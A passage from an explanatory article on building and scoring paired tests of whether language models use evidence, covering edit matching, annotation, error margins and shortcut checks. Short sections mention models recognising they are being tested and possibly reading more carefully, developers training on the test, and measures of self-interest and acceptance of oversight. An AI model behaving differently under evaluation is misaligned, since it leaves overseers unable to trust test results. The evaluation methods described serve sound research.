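Correcting that failure requires different training from changing the threshold. When Dong and colleagues retrained models to act more readily, the criterion shifted but sensitivity did not change significantly. Training on the correct answers shifted the criterion and also raised sensitivity.

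A model can become more cautious without becoming much less useful. When Marshall and colleagues retested Gemini 3.1 Pro in July 2026, after Google had apparently changed its safeguards, the model refused 73.5% of dangerous biology questions, up from 45.5%. The share of harmless questions it answered changed by no more than about 2 percentage points.

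## How to build and report a paired test

Suppose an evaluator wants to know whether a model that checks claims against documents uses the documents. The evaluator first names the construct, which here is whether the document supports the claim, regardless of whether the claim is true. The evaluator should also decide before the test that the model makes a mistake if it rejects a supported claim because the claim conflicts with what the model learned in training.

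The evaluator next lists the facts that should change the answer and those that should not. For the claim "The bridge reopened in May", the reopening date should matter, but the cost of the repairs should not. The evaluator avoids edits that would make people disagree about whether the document supports the claim, such as saying that the bridge reopened in May but only to pedestrians.

Each item then needs two edited documents.

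| Version | What the document says | Right answer |
|---|---|---|
| Original | After repairs, the bridge reopened on 12 May. | Supported |
| Reworded | Following repairs, the bridge reopened on 12 May. | Supported |
| Reversed | After repairs, the bridge reopened on 12 June. | Not supported |

In half of the items, the original document should contradict the claim, so that reversing the document makes "supported" the right answer. Otherwise a model could raise its score by answering "not supported" whenever a document looks edited.

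### Matching the two edits

Each edit in the table replaces a single word, so the reversal can't change more answers just by being the larger edit.

*Compared to What?* (Yang, Levy and colleagues, 2026) shows that the effect of an edit can be misleading without a comparison. Swapping the patient's gender in 919 medical questions changed 14.9% of DeepSeek-R1's answers, but paraphrasing one sentence changed 14.1%, so the first figure alone does not show that the model relies on gender. The researchers then reanalyzed an earlier study that had reported effects of gender and writing style on medical advice. They compared each edit with paraphrases that changed about the same share of the text, and only 5 of 120 tests found that the edit had a significantly larger effect.

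Some edits are hard to match. In Chen and colleagues' study of AI judges, strengthening a quantifier typically changed a sentence's length by 3%, while removing a condition changed it by 13%. An evaluator can instead measure how often answers change at each level of edit strength and compare the two kinds of edit at the same level. *Enhancing Assessment of Self-Consistency in LLM Explanations using Perturbation Strength* (2026) does this for edits to questions and edits to a model's written reasoning.

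There may also be differences other than size. In the bridge example, only the reversed document contains a new date, so a model might react to any changed date. A third version could test for this by changing the date a different bridge reopened.

An edit should also leave the rest of the document consistent. If a later paragraph describes a reopening ceremony in May, changing an earlier date to June creates a contradiction, and the right answer is no longer clear. *GENIE* (2026), which introduces a measure of how novel a text is, checked that each edit fully changed its target and nothing else. Edits to a text's plot, social atmosphere or perspective also changed other features, which suggests that some features can't change alone.

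### Checking the edits with people

People should decide which edits are relevant, as three annotators did for Chen and colleagues. The annotators also had to quote the words that went beyond the evidence, and were allowed to say they couldn't tell. The researchers decided in advance to drop any kind of edit on which the annotators agreed less than 75% of the time.

This rule uses raw agreement because using kappa would have excluded some of the best edits. For formality changes, annotators agreed 97.6% of the time, but kappa was only 0.32 because almost every label was "same".

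People confirmed 85% of the relevant edits and, for the three kinds of irrelevant edit that met the agreement rule, 98%. At those rates, an evaluator needs to start with about 240 items to get 200 with two usable edits. If three people label both edits for each item, they will make 1,440 judgements, which is 24 hours of work in total at a minute each.

Automated checks can reduce this work if the evaluator also tests the checker. *Do MLLM Judges Judge the Edit?* used AI models to check that cosmetic changes to a picture had not spoiled it. It measured the models' false alarms on unaltered pictures and their misses on deliberately damaged ones. People then inspected 30 examples of each kind of change.

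### Control runs and minimum scores

The evaluator also asks about each claim without a document to get a no-evidence baseline, and asks about each original document twice to measure how often answers change by chance.

Repeating the test unchanged matters more for some models than for others. In *Do MLLM Judges Judge the Edit?*, the share of verdicts that reversed when a comparison was repeated ranged from 1.0% to 10.5% across judges. One Gemini 3.5 judge's ratings for following instructions shifted by an average of 1.8 points out of 10 when it was told which model had supposedly made a picture. They shifted by about as much when the researchers changed nothing, so the 1.8-point shift alone doesn't show bias.

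*A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (Kaplan, 2026) compares such repeats to weighing the same object twice on a scale. A scale must also give the right reading for a known weight, so Kaplan trained models on known shares of harmful advice and checked that his measure detected the difference. In a paired test, an evaluator could replace half of the documents with unrelated ones and check that R falls by about half.

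Before running the test, the evaluator chooses minimum scores, for example 0.90 for S and 0.80 for R. There is no standard choice, because the right minimums depend on which mistakes are more serious. But the two minimums should add up to well over 1, since a model that ignores the document can reach any pair of scores that add up to 1.

### Calculating the scores

Suppose the 200-item test gives these results.

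| What the model sees the second time | Answers that differ from the first | Score |
|---|---|---|
| The same document | 6 of 200 | 3% run-to-run variation |
| The reworded document | 11 of 200 | S = 189/200 = 0.945 |
| The reversed document | 64 of 200 | R = 64/200 = 0.32 |

S + R − 1 is 0.265. The model meets the minimum for stability but not for responsiveness, because it kept its answer on 136 of the 200 reversed documents. These scores are close to the averages for Chen and colleagues' judges.

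Subtracting the run-to-run variation leaves 2.5 points of change due to rewording and 29 due to reversal. The difference between them is still 26.5 points, because random changes affect both rates equally and cancel out in S + R − 1. Subtraction slightly overcorrects R, however, because a random change can also hide a real one. If *e* is the rate at which answers change on a repeat, and random changes are equally likely on every item, then

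corrected R = (R − *e*)/(1 − 2*e*) = (0.32 − 0.03)/(1 − 0.06) = 0.31

The right answers are known here, so the evaluator can also measure accuracy. Suppose the model is right on 149 of the original documents (74.5%) and 109 of the reversed ones (54.5%), and would be right on 140 (70%) from the claims alone. The original documents then add only 4.5 points. A model that relies heavily on memory would produce this pattern, because the original documents usually agree with what it remembers and the reversed ones don't.

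A stricter score counts the pairs in which the model is right about both the original and the reversed document. If the model was right both times in 61 of the 64 pairs where its answer changed, this score is 30.5%. A model that always gives the same answer is right half the time but never gets both documents in a pair right. *StartLux-Decision* (Zhuang, Su and colleagues, 2026) uses the same rule in DecisionPivot, a benchmark whose paired cases differ in one decisive detail. Its 9-billion-parameter model got 22.3% of pairs right without reasoning and 59.9% when it could reason about cases it was unsure of.

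### Sample size and margins of error

With *n* items, the usual 95% margin of error for R is

1.96 × √[R(1 − R)/*n*] = 1.96 × √[0.32 × 0.68/200] = 0.065

The interval therefore runs from 25.5% to 38.5%, a margin of about 6.5 points either way. The model clearly fails the minimum of 0.80, but this test could not reliably distinguish it from a model with an R of 0.36. Halving the margin would take 800 items, and with 50 items the margin would be 13 points.

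The formula is unreliable for proportions near 0 or 1. If all 200 answers stayed the same after rewording, it would give a margin of error of zero. The Wilson interval, another standard method, would run from 0.98 to 1.

The margin of error for S + R − 1 should account for the pairing. Suppose 57 answers changed only after reversal, 4 only after rewording and 7 after both. The margin is then 6.7 points, but it would be 7.2 if the evaluator had used separate items for the two edits. The benefit of pairing varies. *What Paired Evaluations Reveal under Visual Perturbations* (2026) reports that pairing reduced the standard error of a change in accuracy by about 40% when images were corrupted digitally and by less than 10% in one extreme condition.

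Several edits of one document provide less information than the same number of edits of different documents. If the results for *m* edits of one document have a correlation of ρ, the variance is 1 + (*m* − 1)ρ times that for unrelated edits. With 40 documents, five reversals of each and a correlation of 0.5, the variance triples and the margin of error for R grows from 6.5 to 11 points. Kaplan's tests of self-interest and of accepting oversight each have 180 prompts but only 30 distinct questions, so he treats the questions as the independent units. *evalci* (2026), a software package for such calculations, cites work by Miller in which margins that allowed for repeated sampling were more than three times the usual ones.

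Comparing many models also produces false alarms. Seven models make 21 pairs, so even if all seven were equally good, about one comparison would be significant at the 5% level on average. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (2026) therefore fits one statistical model to all the scores. *Figurative and Cultural Knowledge in LLMs* (2026) ran 72 tests on sets of 150 to 198 questions and found five significant results, when chance alone would produce three or four.

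The published result should give S and R separately, with their margins, the run-to-run variation, the no-evidence baseline and the kinds of edit used. It should also state whether the model could reason before answering, because this can affect the answers. Kaplan trained Qwen3.5-9B on medical advice, up to three-quarters of it harmful. With reasoning on, the model's answers were indistinguishable from those of a model trained only on good advice, but with reasoning off, they got steadily worse as the harmful share rose.

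### What good scores can miss

A model can pass a paired test by using the wrong feature of the evidence. Suppose it answers "supported" whenever every important word of the claim appears in the document. It would handle "12 May" and "12 June" correctly, so it could score high on both S and R. But it would also accept the claim if the document said that the bridge closed in May and reopened in August.

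*Consistency Without Alignment* (Huynh, 2026) measured a gap of this kind in a task based on a board game. A model is given a secret pair of objects, such as a grapefruit and a faucet, and has to help someone else pick it out from 100 pairs. It can send only one of six size descriptions. "About the size of a football" fits this pair best, but it also fits 468 of the 1,118 objects in the study. "About the size of a chicken egg" fits less well but rules out more of the other pairs.

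Huynh could calculate exactly how much each description would help a listener who took it literally. On a scale where the most helpful choice scores 1, always sending the best-fitting description averages 0.69 and choosing at random averages 0.46. These references are independent of the models' behavior because they come from the task itself.

He tested seven open models of up to 8 billion parameters and scored their choices in three ways, giving 21 combinations. To measure whether choices depended on the objects, he asked about each pair twice with the descriptions in a different order. He then subtracted the agreement that the model's general preference for certain descriptions would produce. This works like S + R − 1, with other pairs of objects in place of relevant edits.

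All 21 combinations responded to the objects, but in eight of them the models' choices were statistically indistinguishable from random ones in how much they would help the listener. Across the combinations, the correlation between responding to the objects and doing better than random was only 0.30. One version of Qwen3-8B had one of the four highest scores for responding to the objects, yet it averaged only 0.02 above random choice in helpfulness. Its choices depended on something about the objects, but Huynh could not identify what.

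This is one study of one artificial task. It used 125 items, so it could have missed a small advantage over random choice. The models responded reliably to only one of the four object properties tested, size, and the study does not yet include human answers. Six of the eight combinations came from models not trained to follow instructions. Among the Qwen models with that training, 11 of 12 combinations did better than random.

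For the document test, an evaluator can list the shortcuts a model might use, such as matching words or relying on memory, and work out the answer each would produce on every item. The evaluator can then check whether the model is using a shortcut by looking at the items where that shortcut gives the wrong answer. Truth probes needed the same kind of check, because a probe that had learned the wrong feature could still satisfy the consistency loss.

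### Changes in probability

R misses changes in confidence that leave the answer the same. Yang and colleagues found that comparing probabilities detects effects much better than counting changed answers. When a model doesn't report probabilities, the evaluator can estimate them by asking each question many times.

Probabilities also make it easier to test a model by removing evidence. The evaluator deletes the passage that supports the answer, measures how far the answer's probability falls, and subtracts the change caused by deleting an irrelevant passage of similar length. The second deletion controls for the effect of shortening the document.

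Zhuang and colleagues tested their own models, which give a probability for each answer option. They removed a supporting sentence from the evidence for factual claims, or a supporting paragraph from the material for a question. The probability of the supported answer fell in 90% to 97% of cases, depending on the model, with average falls of 0.29 to 0.61. When they instead added an irrelevant sentence or removed an irrelevant paragraph, the average change was within 0.015 of zero.

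This is good evidence that the models use the supporting passages, but increases and decreases can cancel in an average, so individual probabilities may have moved by more than the average of 0.015 after irrelevant changes. For the factual claims, the two edits also differed in form, since the control added a sentence while the main test removed one.

Bouke applies the idea to each sentence of a model's answer. Bouke (2026), in *Sentence-Level Context Sensitivity as a Training-Free Detector of Unsupported Content*, uses a second model to calculate how likely each sentence is with and without the source documents:

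gap = average over the sentence's tokens of [log *p*(token with sources) − log *p*(token without sources)]

A small gap suggests that the sentence doesn't depend on the sources. On a benchmark of summaries and answers in which people had marked the unsupported statements, an unsupported sentence had a smaller gap than a supported one 72% to 75% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. A prompted AI judge told the two apart 85% of the time but needed about 47 times as much computation as the least computationally demanding version of Bouke's method.

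On short factual questions, the figure for the gap fell to 60%. If a model has already learned a fact, it assigns the sentence a high probability with or without the source, so a well-supported sentence can look unsupported. Deleting one passage at a time also changes little if another passage contains the same fact, so an evaluator should remove all copies of a fact together. The gap measures how the second model depends on the sources, which may differ from how the model that wrote the answer depends on them.

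### Costs and objections

For some tasks, software can work out the correct answer after each edit, so people don't have to label every edit. In DecisionPivot, for example, a program applies written rules to each case. But these tasks mostly involve mathematics, code or explicit rules. For some open questions, people can't agree that any particular edit should change the answer. R is then undefined, and the evaluator can report only S.

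A language model that writes the reversed documents may also phrase them slightly differently, which the tested model could detect. To check, the evaluator can train a simple classifier to tell reworded documents from reversed ones without seeing the claims, and rewrite the edits if it succeeds. Telling the editing model to avoid a phrase may not be enough. Chen and colleagues tried this three times before they began automatically rejecting edits with phrases such as "as is well known". The automatic rejection cut the share of padded edits that people considered relevant from 67% to 11%.

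A more serious problem is that models can often detect when they are being tested. Kaplan reviews evidence that this ability grows with model size, and cites an outside evaluator that declined to give an assessment of a model's alignment because the model seemed to recognize the tests. In his own data, the questions that looked most like tests gave much the same results as the others, but he can't rule out that recognizing the test affected the answers.

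A model that detects a paired test can't use that to pick the right answer, because both documents look equally artificial. But it may read more carefully than it would in ordinary use, so R could be too high. Evaluators can reduce this risk by mixing the edited documents with real ones.

Developers might also train on the test. If they reward only stability, they can damage responsiveness without noticing. *Evaluating invariance training with certified answer-changing controls in neural graph algorithms* (Dong and Qin, 2026) demonstrates this with models that find the set of links with the lowest total weight that connects every point in a network. Attaching a new piece to the network by a single link can't change which of the original links belong to that set, so Dong and Qin trained a model to ignore such attachments. Attaching a piece by two links can change the answer, and so can lowering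 the weight of one of the original links.

On small networks, the training left accuracy almost unchanged and made the model more stable. Its response to cheaper links stayed near 99.5%, so a test that used only those edits would have shown no harm. But its response to two-link attachments fell from 97.6% to between 66% and 79%, depending on the training method. The model had partly learned to ignore attachments of any kind. A test of such a model should therefore include relevant edits that look like the irrelevant ones the model learned to ignore.

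Training on both kinds of edit with correct answers is safer, because a constant answer can't score well. But the benefit may be narrow. When Zhuang and colleagues added new kinds of training data, accuracy rose by 8.6 points on 18 tasks of the same kinds and by only 0.3 points on others. So an evaluator should withhold some kinds of edit from the developer, not just some documents.

### When a consistency test is enough

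A consistency test is enough if the aim is only to find errors or to measure how much a model's answers vary by chance.

Sometimes consistency itself is the property that matters. *Cross-Lingual Exploration for Parametric Knowledge* (Diskind, Trainin and colleagues, 2026) tested models on the same factual questions in up to 13 languages. Someone who asks for a fact in Japanese should get the same answer as someone who asks in English, and the researchers treat this agreement as valuable apart from accuracy. The questions come without documents, so there is no evidence to edit. Different questions must still have different answers, or a model could pass by giving the same answer every time.

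Other results can also make the second edit unnecessary. Suppose half of the claims are supported, and a model judges 95% of all claims correctly with the documents and 50% without them. It could not reach 95% without using something in the documents, so all that remains is to check whether wording affects its answers, which a paraphrase test can do. The blank-image study had no such gap on most of its questions, which the model answered correctly every time with or without the image.
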